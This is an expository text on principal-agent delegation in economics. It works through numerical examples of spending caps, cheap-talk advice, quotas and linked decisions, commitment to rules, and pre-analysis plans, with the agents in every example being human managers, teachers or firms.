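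Rough advice can survive. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative advice that the owner can trust consists of two messages, "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds by spending the average for each group, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the manager would like to spend 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so he does not mind which message he sends. Below 0.3 he prefers to say "low" and above it he prefers to say "high", so he has no reason to lie. The owner's expected loss is

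(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 = 0.0308

This is three times her loss under full discretion. More generally, if the manager can credibly send N different messages, her loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

N can be any whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With two messages, the second term equals b², which is the entire loss under full discretion, and with more messages it is larger. So in this model, whenever the owner can learn anything from the manager's advice, she would do better to let the manager decide.

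Dessein proved a more general version in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A principal would rather delegate to a better informed agent than ask his advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the circumstances. In the example, full discretion is better than one fixed amount until the bias reaches 0.289, the standard deviation of θ.

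An owner can lose by keeping the final word, even though she could always follow the manager's advice, because she wouldn't follow it. When a manager with full discretion spends 0.5, she can work out that the right amount was 0.4, and she would cut the order if she still could. A manager who expects the cut will not reveal so much. Delegation therefore depends on her keeping her promise not to interfere. Dessein similarly finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

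The result has exceptions. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's information through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official makes the information less precise to serve his own interest, which makes the junior more willing to provide it. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better by relying on this filtered information than by delegating.

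Another exception arises when the expert chooses what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert whose interests partly overlap with the decision maker's. If he can decide, he learns which option is best for him and takes it. If he has to persuade her, she discounts advice based on what is best for him. This sometimes leads him to look for information that is equally useful to both of them, and then asking for advice is better than delegating.

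### When one unbroken range is best

The cap leaves the manager a continuous range of options. The owner could instead remove some options from the middle, but in the standard case this only hurts her. If she forbids spending between 0.4 and 0.6, a manager who wanted 0.45 goes down to 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 goes up to 0.6. These shifts cancel out on average, so his spending is as biased as before but fits the order less closely.

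Alonso and Matouschek work out the best set of options for a wide range of preferences. They find that a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. They apply their results to monopoly regulation and legislative rules.

With some kinds of disagreement, the owner does better if she leaves a gap in the range of spending she allows. Suppose the manager is timid rather than extravagant. He knows θ, but he moves his spending only a quarter as far from 0.5 as the owner would like, so he spends 0.6 when the right amount is 0.9. Under full discretion, her loss is 0.0469. If she allows only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks the one on the correct side of 0.5, and her loss falls to 0.0208. The owner therefore needs to know, before she sets limits, whether the manager always wants to spend more than she does or responds too little to the facts.

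### Judging a proposal without seeing the alternatives

Spending limits depend on the owner being able to list the options in advance. Often the manager searches for options, and the owner sees only the one he brings back. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) compares what the owner gets from such a search with what she could get by searching herself.

In their main model, the agent examines n candidates and proposes one. The principal can tell how good the proposal is for her, but she doesn't see the other n − 1. She announces a minimum standard and rejects anything below it. However much the agent's interests differ from hers, a well-chosen standard gives her at least half of what she would expect from examining the same number of candidates herself. The guarantee rises to about 63% if a candidate's value to the agent is unrelated to its value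 to her and no single value occurs with positive probability.

Suppose the manager gets four offers, each equally likely to have any value to the owner between 0 and 1, and he chooses among them for private reasons unrelated to that value. Without a standard, she expects 0.50. If she could see all four and pick the best, she would expect 0.80. If she sets a minimum standard of 0.53, she expects about 0.70, which includes the roughly 8% of cases where no offer meets the standard and she gets nothing.

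The guarantee of one half comes from prophet inequalities, which are mathematical results about a gambler who sees offers one at a time and has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. By accepting the first offer above a well-chosen threshold, he can expect at least half as much as someone who knew all the offers in advance. The principal's standard works like the gambler's threshold, because it ensures that whatever the agent picks is reasonably good. When only one candidate meets the standard, the agent has to propose that one.

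To set the standard, the principal has to know how many candidates the agent examined, but not how much the agent gains from any of them. If the manager collects two offers instead of four, the best standard falls from 0.53 to 0.33. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched can be more important than knowing his interest in the proposal. A record of the offers the manager collected is therefore useful even if the owner pays no bonus for it.

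### Limits that make the manager investigate

The manager in the cap example already knows θ. If he had to make an effort to find it out, the limits would affect whether he did. The economist Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that a principal can use limits to encourage this effort. As Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, if the principal bans an option that looks safe beforehand, the agent may work harder to find out which of the riskier options is right. In Szalay's model, the principal and the agent agree on the best choice once they know the facts, and they conflict only because the agent has to make the effort to investigate.

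Suppose we change the spending example so that the manager has no bias, but learning θ costs him 0.10 per order. If he doesn't investigate, he spends 0.5 and loses 0.0833, the same as the owner. That loss is less than the 0.10 cost of learning θ, so he doesn't investigate.

Now suppose the owner forbids spending between 0.36 and 0.64. A manager who hasn't investigated has to spend 0.36 or 0.64, and his expected loss rises to

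1/12 + 0.14² = 0.1029

A manager who has investigated loses something only when the right amount lies in the forbidden range, and then he can spend the nearest permitted amount. His average loss is

2 × 0.14³ / 3 = 0.0018

Investigating now reduces the manager's loss by 0.1011, which slightly outweighs the effort. So he investigates, and the owner's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0018 per order. The amount is wrong on 28% of orders, but by at most 0.14. Including his effort, the manager's loss rises from 0.0833 to 0.1018 per order, an increase of less than a quarter of the owner's gain.

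The owner has to judge the width of the gap well. If investigating actually lowers the manager's payoff by 0.12, he will remain ignorant, and she will lose 0.1029 instead of the 0.0833 she would lose with an ignorant manager and no limits. A wider gap would make him investigate even then, but it would also exclude more good choices. If she allowed only 0 and 1, she would lose 0.0833 even with a fully informed manager.

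Ball and Gao (2024) model an agent who must be motivated to investigate and is biased towards high decisions. One of the best sets of permitted decisions in their model has a gap around the decision he would favour without investigating, and a cap on high decisions. The gap encourages him to investigate, and the cap limits the effect of his bias when he learns that a high decision is appropriate. If the best cap is low enough to exclude his initial favourite, no gap is necessary. A small bias can even help the principal, because the agent's initial favourite then differs from hers and she loses less by banning it.

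Ilinov and colleagues reach a different conclusion in a different setting. In their main model, each circumstance has exactly one right option, which is worth 1 to both parties, and every other option is worth 0. The agent can investigate whatever he likes, but investigating lowers his payoff in proportion to how much it reduces his uncertainty (measured by Shannon entropy). They prove that a principal can never gain by restricting the agent's options in this model.

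The two results differ mainly in how much harm a near miss does. With squared losses, spending 0.5 is almost never exactly right, but it is never off by more than 0.5. An ignorant manager can therefore play safe by spending a middle amount, and the owner can ban middle amounts with little loss because the neighbouring amounts are nearly as good. In the model with one right option, no choice limits the loss from being wrong. The safest option is the one most likely to be right, and banning it loses the full value whenever it is right. Choosing how many spare bolts to keep in stock is like the first model, since a few too many or too few hardly matter, while choosing the thread of a bolt is like the second, since a bolt with nearly the right thread still doesn't fit.

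Instead of restricting the options, the principal in *Optimally Biased Expertise* can choose whom to employ. Candidates have the same preferences as she does but different initial beliefs. If she thinks one of two options is right with probability p, the best agent for her is one who puts that probability at

√p / (√p + √(1 − p))

For example, suppose the owner thinks her usual supplier is right for 70% of orders and a newcomer for the rest. The formula recommends a manager who puts the figure at about 60%. To see what she gains, take a moderate cost of information (0.72 per unit of entropy, measured in natural logarithms, when a right choice is worth 1) and assume that her own belief is correct:

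| Manager's initial belief in the usual supplier | Right when the usual supplier is best | Right when the newcomer is best | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, like the owner | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A manager who never investigated would be right 70% of the time. A manager who starts at 50% investigates most but is too ready to choose the newcomer. One who starts at 60% investigates more than a manager who thinks like the owner, and still leans towards the supplier that is more often right. In a simpler version of the model, where an agent can learn either everything or nothing, there is no trade-off, and the most uncertain agent is the best choice.

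Ilinov and colleagues prove that bans fail in their model when the agent shares the principal's beliefs, so the result also applies to an owner who cannot replace her manager. Their alternative, hiring a manager who disagrees with her, requires that she can observe what candidates believe, perhaps from positions they have taken in public, and that enough of them disagree with her by the right amount.

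In this model it also makes no difference whether the agent decides or only recommends, because the principal always does best by following the recommendation. This is another difference from Crawford and Sobel's model, where the two parties would disagree about what to do even if both knew all the facts.

### When the owner does not know the odds

To place the cap at 1 − b, the owner had to know that all values of θ were equally likely. A company entering a new market may have no reliable estimate of how often each situation will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. It keeps the squared losses and the constant bias, but assumes the principal knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. She judges each rule by its expected loss at the value of θ where it performs worst, and chooses the rule with the smallest such loss.

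With a fixed set of options, her worst loss is smallest at one of two extremes. If the manager's bias b is at most 1/2, she should give him full discretion, and her worst loss is b². If b is larger, she should fix spending at 1/2, and her worst loss is 1/4. Compromises such as a cap don't lower the worst loss, because if the manager's choices respond to the facts at all, he overspends by at least b for some value of θ.

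She can do better by drawing the permitted options at random. If the bias is 0.5, for example, she can allow only 0.25 with probability 1/3 and anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3. The manager sees which of these applies before he chooses. The single amount works well when θ is low and the range works well when θ is close to 1, but each works badly at the other end. Mixing them reduces her worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

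The best rule consists of a default, a gap and a permitted upper range. The default is always available and equals

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

The rule always excludes every option between the default, a₀, and 2b − a₀, where b is the bias. Above this gap, the manager may also get a range of options whose floor and ceiling the principal draws at random. The worst expected loss is a₀². With a bias of 0.5, the default is 0.408, the gap extends to 0.592, and the worst expected loss is 0.166.

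The gap between 0.408 and 0.592 keeps the manager from departing from the default. When θ is 0, he would like to spend 0.5. Both ends of the gap are 0.092 away from that, so he is content with the default, but he would take any amount in between if it were available.

The lottery discourages exaggeration. As θ rises, the manager's spending becomes higher on average and more variable. Both parties dislike variability because their losses are squared. A manager who acted as if θ were higher than it is would get an average he likes better but a less predictable outcome. The principal cannot pay him to be moderate, so she uses risk instead. Because the risk also hurts her, the best rule includes only as much as it takes to discourage exaggeration.

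A company could carry out the rule in stages. Headquarters draws the floor of the upper range by lottery and announces it. The local manager then either keeps the default or asks to go further. If he asks, a second lottery decides whether he gets the upper range or has to return to the default. He needs to know the floor before he asks, because otherwise he would have to decide based on the average of all possible floors. The paper by He and colleagues compares this to the stages of approval that firms use for large investments, where a project stays small until it clears a hurdle and then gets a much larger budget. It also gives the example of a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate. Both practices resemble the rule in having a default and a gap above it, but neither is known to involve a deliberate lottery.

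The rule improves on full discretion much more when the manager's bias is large. It lowers the worst loss by a third at a bias of 0.5, by about 9% at 0.3, and by less than 2% at 0.2. At 0.1 the reduction is about 0.01%, because the gap almost vanishes. An owner who doesn't know the odds and has a mildly biased manager can therefore give him full discretion.

Protecting against the worst case also raises the average loss if the odds turn out to be ordinary. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and all values of θ are equally likely. The rule then loses an average of 0.077 per order, compared with 0.054 for a cap at 0.7. An owner with enough past orders to estimate the odds should use that estimate.

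In the standard case, the best cap equals the average θ among the orders it affects. When all values of θ are equally likely, only one cap meets this condition. Under the worst odds for the principal, every cap that starts to limit the manager at a value of θ up to 1 − b meets it, so a principal who knew those odds would have no reason to prefer one of these caps to another.

The rule remains the best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias and uses that limit in the formula. Whether it is best depends more on what she knows about θ. When she knows the odds of each value of θ and they satisfy a regularity condition, a plain interval is at least as good as any lottery. Other studies that He and colleagues cite assume she knows the average of θ but nothing else about the odds, and they find that the best rule is again an interval, or a random choice among intervals, without the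 gap.

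## Judging many decisions together

A cap on spending applies to each order separately. Even if the manager's bias is small, he overspends on most orders, and the owner cannot object to any one of them because she doesn't know the right amount. She may know more about a whole year of orders. For example, she may not be able to tell whether a particular part needed the expensive supplier, but she knows from experience that about a fifth of parts do. If the manager buys half of all parts from that supplier, he is probably using it too often.

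She can act on this knowledge by setting a *quota*, a requirement on how often the manager chooses each option across many cases. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives the example of a grading curve, which fixes how many students can get each grade. An instructor who likes to give high grades can't give everyone an A, so he has to decide which students deserve one most. The paper also mentions the American programmes that identify doctors who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of their patients.

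### Funding exactly half

Suppose the manager now decides which projects the company funds. He can tell good projects from bad ones and the owner can't. On average half of all projects are good, and each project's quality is independent of the others'. The manager would like the company to fund every project, but he prefers good ones. If he decides freely, he funds them all, and half of his decisions are wrong. The owner would do no better by rejecting them all.

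Now the owner requires him to fund exactly half. A bad project can then get money only by taking the place of another project, so the manager funds a bad one only when he has run out of good ones. The remaining mistakes come from chance. With four projects, exactly two are good with probability 6/16, and he makes no mistakes. With probability 8/16 there are one or three good projects, and he has to fund one bad project or reject one good one. With probability 2/16 all four are alike, and he gets two wrong. The expected number of mistakes is

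8/16 × 1 + 2/16 × 2 = 0.75

or 18.75% of the four decisions. For any even number of projects K, the expected share of wrong decisions is

½ × C(K, K/2) / 2ᴷ ≈ 0.4 / √K

where C(K, K/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the projects. Ball and Kattwinkel prove a simpler upper limit for cases of two kinds, 1/(2√K), which also holds when the two kinds are not equally common.

| Projects judged together | Expected share of wrong decisions | Upper limit |
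|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 25% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With only two projects, the quota halves the share of mistakes. After that, the owner needs four times as many projects to halve it again.

The quota also gives the manager a reason to find out which projects are good. A manager who can fund everything has no use for this information, because it would not change what he does. Under a quota with many projects, investigating lets him fund the good half instead of a random half. His gain per project is a quarter of the difference between what a good project and a bad one are worth to him, so he investigates if that outweighs the effort per project.

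### The linking mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that this approach works for a broad class of decisions. With one agent, their linking mechanism has four steps:

1. The principal settles which decision she would want for each type of case, such as funding good projects and rejecting bad ones.
2. She works out how often each type should occur among K cases, rounding to whole numbers.
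3. The agent looks at all K cases and reports a type for each. He has to report each type exactly as often as she worked out in step 2.
4. She applies her rule to every report as if it were true.

With a single agent, the principal can skip the reports and put the quota on his choices, as the owner did with the projects.

The agent has no reason to swap two true reports. If he called a good project bad and a bad one good, the totals would stay the same, but he would get the bad project instead of the good one. He misreports only when the actual mix of cases differs from the expected one. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of cases he misreports falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions.

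The mechanism also works for groups. In one example, two people choose between options a and b. Each is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to care a little (1) or a lot (2). Suppose they vote and toss a coin when they disagree. They disagree on half of all decisions, and on half of those, one of them cares more than the other. That person loses the toss half the time, so one decision in eight is wrong. Asking them how much they care doesn't help if they decide only one question, because both would say "a lot". If they decide four questions together, each person must report strong support once and weak support once for each option. They can't claim to care strongly about everything, so they save their strong reports for the questions that matter most to them.

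Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium of the mechanism gives each participant almost what he would get if everyone told the truth. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour.) The mechanism needs no payments. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version in which the losses shrink exponentially as the number of linked bargains grows.

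A quota can also reduce participants' need to guess what others will do. Ball and Kattwinkel describe two committee members who vote on many issues, each with a left, a centre and a right policy. If one believes the other leans right, he has a reason to vote left when he wants the centre, to offset the other's vote. If each has to give exactly a third of his votes to each policy, he knows the other's votes balance overall, so he can vote for what he wants.

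### Which rules a quota can enforce

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem is about rules that are efficient for the people who report. For a manager who wants every project funded, the efficient rule is to fund everything, which isn't the rule the owner wants. Ball and Kattwinkel work out which other rules a quota can enforce. With one agent, the condition is that for every way τ of reshuffling the types,

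∑ u(x(θ), θ) ≥ ∑ u(x(τ(θ)), θ)

Here θ is the true type of a case, x(θ) is the decision the principal wants for that type, and u is the value of that decision to the agent. Each sum runs over all types. The condition, called cyclical monotonicity, means that the agent can't gain overall by systematically confusing one type with another.

In the funding example, the only way to reshuffle is to call good projects bad and bad ones good. If funding a good project is worth g to the manager and funding a bad one is worth h, the condition is g ≥ h. The manager can strongly want bad projects funded, as long as he wants good ones funded at least as much.

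Ball and Kattwinkel prove that with enough cases, a quota comes arbitrarily close to any rule that meets this condition. No other way of linking decisions can do this for a rule that does not meet the condition, even if the principal can add payments.

### When the owner does not know the manager's aims

The owner may know only that her manager prefers to spend more on better projects, not whether he is extravagant, stingy or inclined to exaggerate small differences. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the arrangement that gives the owner the best result if the manager's aims are the worst possible for her. He finds that under this arrangement every manager, whatever his aims, behaves as if he shared the owner's preferences. Depending on the setting, the arrangement can be a ranking, a budget or a sequential quota.

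Under a ranking, the owner fixes four grants in advance, say $400,000, $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000. The manager ranks four projects, and the top-ranked one gets the largest grant. An extravagant manager and a stingy one would disagree about how much to spend in total but would send the same ranking.

A budget fixes the total and leaves the division to the manager. This removes his bias in the earlier spending example, where the right amount for an order is θ and he would like to spend θ + b. Suppose the owner now fixes his total spending at an average of 1/2 per order and lets him go slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. With squared losses, he does best to spread any shortfall equally over all orders, so on each order he spends

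a = θ + (½ − θ̄)

where θ̄ is the average of the right amounts that year. The bias b has disappeared from the formula. The owner loses (½ − θ̄)² per order, which averages 1/(12K) for K orders. If the bias is 0.1, the best cap on each order loses her 0.0087, a budget for ten orders loses 0.0083, and a budget for 100 orders loses only 0.0008. If the bias is 0.3, a budget for just two orders, at 0.0417, is already better than the best cap on each one, at 0.0540.

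The owner can improve on the fixed total by letting the manager spend less. Frankel's *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (2016) studies a constant bias and squared losses when the right amounts follow a normal distribution. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, it finds that the principal should cap a weighted average of the agent's decisions. In the ten-order example, capping average spending at about 0.54 reduces the owner's loss to roughly 0.006, because the manager spends less than the cap in years when the parts he needs are cheap.

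A sequential quota suits cases that arrive one at a time. The manager decides on each project as it arrives, and must fund a fixed number and reject a fixed number. When projects are simply good or bad, he funds the good ones and rejects the bad ones until he reaches one of the two limits, and he makes the same number of mistakes as if he had seen them all at once. When quality varies by degree, he has to guess whether a better project will come later. Suppose he must fund one of two projects whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If he sees both before deciding, he can expect a value of 0.667. If he has to decide on the first before seeing the second, he should fund it when it is worth more than 0.5, and he can expect 0.625.

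Sequential quotas also require the manager to be patient. Suppose a good project is worth 3 to him and a bad one 1, and he must fund exactly one of his last two projects. Today's project is bad. Waiting gets him a project worth 2 on average, but if he values the next decision less than half as much as this one, he funds the bad project today. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore prove their result for decisions over time only when the participants are patient enough.

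### Hiring by average test score

A company that hires staff often knows each applicant's test result, while the manager who interviews the applicants learns things the test misses but may also have favourites. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) models the company's policy as a rule that sets each applicant's chance of acceptance based on their test result and their position in the manager's ranking. Among applicants with the same test result, the rule must give those he ranks higher at least as good a chance as those he ranks lower, because otherwise he would change his ranking.

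Sometimes the best policy is simply to let the manager hire whomever he likes, as long as the average test score of the people he hires is high enough. For example, suppose he has to hire two of four applicants, who scored 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the average must be at least 65. He can hire the applicant who scored 50, but only together with the one who scored 80. He can also hire the applicants who scored 70 and 60. A minimum score of 65 for each person would have left him only the pair who scored 80 and 70. The average requirement lets him act on a strong impression from an interview, but he has to offset a low score with a high one, so he has reason to save the exceptions for the applicants he is most convinced about.

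### One misreport can lead to others

Jackson and Sonnenschein's original proof contained an error. They called an agent approximately truthful if he misreports as few cases as the quota allows, and claimed that the mechanism always has an equilibrium in which agents behave this way. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with three cases. The true types are A, A and B, and the agent has to report one A, one B and one C. He could satisfy the quota with one false report, by calling one of the A cases C. But if the decision meant for C would be terrible for an A case, he prefers to misreport two cases, calling one of the A cases B and the real B case C.

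Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies", and it can be longer. Suppose a teacher must give each of the grades A to E to one of five pupils, who deserve B, C, D, E and E. He could do this by changing only one grade, giving an A to a pupil who deserves an E. If he cares more about high grades for better pupils, he instead moves four pupils up by one grade each.

Ball and colleagues show that the number of false reports can be larger than the minimum, but at most m − 1 times as large, where m is the number of types. The share of reports that are false still approaches zero as the number of cases grows, so the theorem is correct once the definition of approximate truthfulness allows for the extra false reports. With two types, the factor is 1, so the original claim needs no correction.

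The practical consequence is that finely graded quotas need far more cases. For a single agent, Ball and Kattwinkel's general limit on the expected share of wrong decisions is

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K)

For five grades and 100 pupils, this limit is 40%, compared with 5% for two grades. To guarantee 5% with five grades, the school would have to grade 6,400 pupils on the curve together. However, the limit treats all wrong grades as equally bad. Suppose instead that the harm from a wrong grade is the square of the number of grades it is off by. The teacher's cascade of four one-grade changes then does a total harm of 4, while the single change from E to A does a harm of 16. A school that cares most about avoiding large mistakes would prefer the cascade.

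### When the quota is wrong

The most important assumption is that the cases are independent draws from a distribution the principal knows. It lets her predict the totals even though she can't judge any single case. If she is wrong about the totals, the manager has to make mistakes to satisfy her.

Suppose 60 of this year's 100 projects happen to be good. The manager still has to reject 50, so ten good projects get no money. If the owner has misjudged the odds and 60% of projects are good every year, about 10% of decisions will be wrong however many projects she includes. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that with many cases and one agent, the share of wrong decisions is at most m − 1 times the error in the quota, and that no other way of linking decisions can guarantee a smaller share. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, requiring the manager to fund half is still better than full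 discretion as long as fewer than 75% of projects are good.

An owner who doesn't know the odds can estimate them by examining past projects. If she bases the quota on a random sample of 100, the expected share of wrong decisions over the next 100 projects rises from 4.0% to about 5.6%. She does this work once, whereas under direct oversight she would have to examine every new project. The manager mustn't choose the sample, because he would pick good projects to get a larger quota.

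Because the manager always wants more projects, he would treat a flexible quota of 45 to 55 projects out of 100 as a quota of 55. When half of all projects are good, this raises the expected share of mistakes from 4.0% to about 5.8%. If the owner instead asked him about some projects whose funding she had already settled, and used his answers to set the quota for the rest, he would call too many of the first group good. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that this problem is general. Unless the principal's rule already gives the agent his favourite decision in every case, no way of linking decisions without payments can come arbitrarily close to that rule for a whole range of distributions.

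Payments would solve the problem. If a good project is worth 3 to the manager and a bad one is worth 1, the owner could charge his department 2 for each project. He would then fund exactly the good ones, in both ordinary and unusual years. She has to know roughly what projects are worth to him to set this price, but not how many are good.

A manager who could appeal against the quota in an unusual year would appeal every year. The owner can safely adjust it only on evidence that the manager can't influence, such as how many similar projects succeeded at other companies. Jackson and Sonnenschein face a related problem when participants can withdraw. A seller may, by bad luck, value nearly all of her goods highly, and she would then lose by selling as many as the quota implies. They let her withdraw from all the sales together, but not from individual ones. If she could withdraw from individual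 ones, in some settings she could gain by misreporting selectively and then backing out of the deals she disliked.

### When the cases rise and fall together

Knowing the long-run average is not enough if the cases depend on one another. Suppose all the projects use the same new technology, which works in half of all years. Each project is still good half the time, but in any one year they are all good or all bad. A quota of half then gives the wrong decision on half of the projects every year, which is no better on average than funding everything, and adding more projects doesn't help. Weaker dependence also increases mistakes. If each project has a 60% chance of being good in half of the years and a 40% chance in the other half, the expected share of mistakes with 100 projects is about 10%, compared with 4% if the projects were independent.

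McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, study an extreme case of this difficulty. In their model, which uses squared losses, a principal delegates several decisions to one agent. She knows how his preferences differ from hers, but not how likely each circumstance is in any decision or how the circumstances of different decisions are related. She judges every arrangement by how it performs under the worst possible distribution of circumstances. If the two parties disagree in the same way about every decision, she can do no better than to delegate each decision separately.

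In the worst case, the same circumstances occur in every decision. A quota or a budget works by making the agent give up something in one decision to get more in another, which doesn't help when the circumstances never vary. Any rule that links the decisions then gives the principal the same average payoff as some rule for a single decision, so it can't do better than the best single-decision rule. With a constant bias, her worst expected loss per decision equals the loss in *Delegation without Priors*, which studies a single decision whose odds the principal doesn't know.

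This result is consistent with the earlier ones, which assume that the principal knows more. Frankel's 2014 model assumes that she knows the distribution and is unsure about the agent's aims. Ball and Kattwinkel allow her to misjudge the distribution but assume that the cases are independent. An owner with ten years of records usually has some idea of how many projects are good and whether they tend to fail together, so the worst case may be much too pessimistic for her. McGovern and colleagues add that linking might help even a principal without such knowledge if the disagreement differs between decisions in ways their theorem doesn't cover. An example is a manager who would overspend more on machinery than on office supplies.

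### When the manager does not care which cases he picks

A quota controls how many projects the manager funds, but his preferences determine which ones. If he is indifferent between good and bad projects, he might as well choose at random, and half of his decisions will be wrong. If he prefers bad projects, perhaps because their sponsors do him favours, nearly all of his decisions could be wrong.

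The manager is more likely to have mixed motives. Suppose a fifth of the projects come from his friends and are as likely to be good as any others. He funds all of these first and then chooses the best of the rest. Out of 100 projects, he funds about ten bad ones from friends and has to reject about ten good ones from strangers, so around 20% of his decisions are wrong. The owner sees that the manager funded exactly 50, just as an honest manager would.

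He can also get around the quota by inflating the number of proposals. If he may fund half of the proposals submitted, he can ask colleagues to submit 100 hopeless ones and then fund all 100 real proposals. The owner can prevent this by setting the quota as a number instead of a share, but she then has to predict how many real proposals will arrive.

To detect favouritism, she has to look at some individual projects. If she examines ten of the 50 that the manager funded, she can expect to find two bad ones. An honest manager under the same quota would fund a bad project only when good ones ran short, and a sample of ten of that manager's projects would contain 0.4 bad ones on average.

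## Approving a decision rule before the cases arise

Under a quota, the manager chooses which projects get the money, and the owner has to examine some of them to find out whether he favours his friends. She could instead approve his way of choosing before any project arrives, and then require him to follow it.

A decision rule r assigns a choice r(s) to every situation s that might occur. The owner can evaluate it by its average result over all those situations:

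V(r) = ∑ p(s) · u(r(s), s)

Here p(s) is the probability of situation s, and u is the value to her of making that choice in that situation. If the probabilities don't depend on the rule, the best rule picks the best option in each situation, and nobody who shares her aims will want to depart from it. Difficulties arise when other people know the rule and adapt to it, because the rule then changes which situations occur.

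### Keeping to a rule that gives the wrong answer

Suppose a late delivery costs the owner 100. She and the manager agree on a rule that they will drop any supplier who delivers late for a year, although finding a replacement costs them another 150. Taking care costs a supplier 4 per order and reduces its chance of being late from 25% to 5%. Being dropped would cost it 40. Care therefore saves the supplier 0.20 × 40 = 8, and it takes care. The owner's expected cost per order is

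0.05 × (100 + 150) = 12.5

If she never dropped anyone, suppliers would not take care, and her expected cost would be 0.25 × 100 = 25 per order. The rule halves this to 12.5. But once a delivery has arrived late, dropping the supplier only adds 150 to her loss, so the owner, the manager and the supplier would all prefer an exception. If other suppliers then expect exceptions too, her costs rise by 12.5 per order, and after twelve orders she has lost the 150 she saved by keeping the supplier.

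Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument about government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build houses. The government can announce that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, the defences are worth their cost, so a government that always does what is best at the time will build them. People who foresee this will build houses there despite the announcement. Choosing the best action at each point therefore leads to a worse outcome than following a plan the government could not abandon.

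In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an action that falls under it. A person who has made a promise can't defend breaking it just by arguing that breaking it would be best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up that defence. He contrasted such practices with rules of thumb, which summarise what has usually worked and which people may set aside when a case is clearly different. "Get three quotes" can be a rule of thumb, but the rule about late deliveries works only if suppliers believe the owner will apply it even when she would rather not.

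The penalty the owner commits to only needs to be harsh enough to keep the supplier careful. If a six-month suspension costs both sides half as much, taking care still saves the supplier 0.20 × 20 = 4, which just covers the cost of care, and the owner's expected cost falls to 8.75 per order. She can also write exceptions into the rule beforehand, as long as they depend on things the supplier can't influence. For example, exempting a supplier whose factory is hit by a flood doesn't make the others less careful.

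### Research plans fixed before the data

An agent can also defeat a rule by choosing it after he has seen the case. A researcher who can analyse his data in twenty ways may report only the one that worked and present it as the one he had planned. To prevent this, many researchers write a pre-analysis plan before they see the data, stating what they will compare and what they will count as a finding.

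Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, model the relationship between the person who analyses the data and the person who acts on the analysis. The agent might be a drug company and the principal a regulator, who move in this order:

1. The regulator announces how she will decide for each plan and each set of reported results.
2. The company sends her a plan. It may already know something about the drug or about which trials are feasible.
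3. The company sees the results of the trials it managed to complete, and chooses which ones to report.
4. The regulator applies the rule she announced.

The company can hide results but cannot alter them. The regulator does not know which trials took place, so the company can leave out a result and claim that the trial never happened. If she knew, she could demand every result and reject any application that left one out.

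In one of their examples, the company may run trials at two sites. The first site produces a result with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. Each result equals the drug's true effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator wants at most a 5% chance of approving a useless drug. For a drug with a true effect of 2, four possible rules compare as follows:

| Regulator's rule | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of approving the effective drug |
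|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the company reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Count only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Test all the sites named in the plan | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the first rule, the company reports results from one site or both, whichever looks best. Kasy and Spiess calculate that with ten sites, a useless drug would pass almost half the time. Requiring all ten results would not work, because under the probabilities they assume, all ten sites produce results only about 2% of the time. For some beliefs about the drug, the best rule without a plan is to count only the first site, but this wastes the second site. A plan lets the regulator use the company's knowledge of which sites are ready without letting the company pick among results.

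The plan has to come before the results, because afterwards the company would claim to have planned whichever test its results happened to pass. Kasy and Spiess prove that unless the company sends a message before the results, the regulator's decision cannot use what the company privately knew. If the company and the regulator had the same aims, the timing wouldn't matter, because the regulator could believe what the company told her. A single decision-maker whose aims don't change over time doesn't need a plan either.

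For tests of a single hypothesis, they also find the best rule for the regulator. She lets the company specify any test that would approve a useless drug at most 5% of the time if the company reported every result. She then treats each missing result as the worst possible one. The company gains nothing by hiding results and has a reason not to rely on a trial it may be unable to complete.

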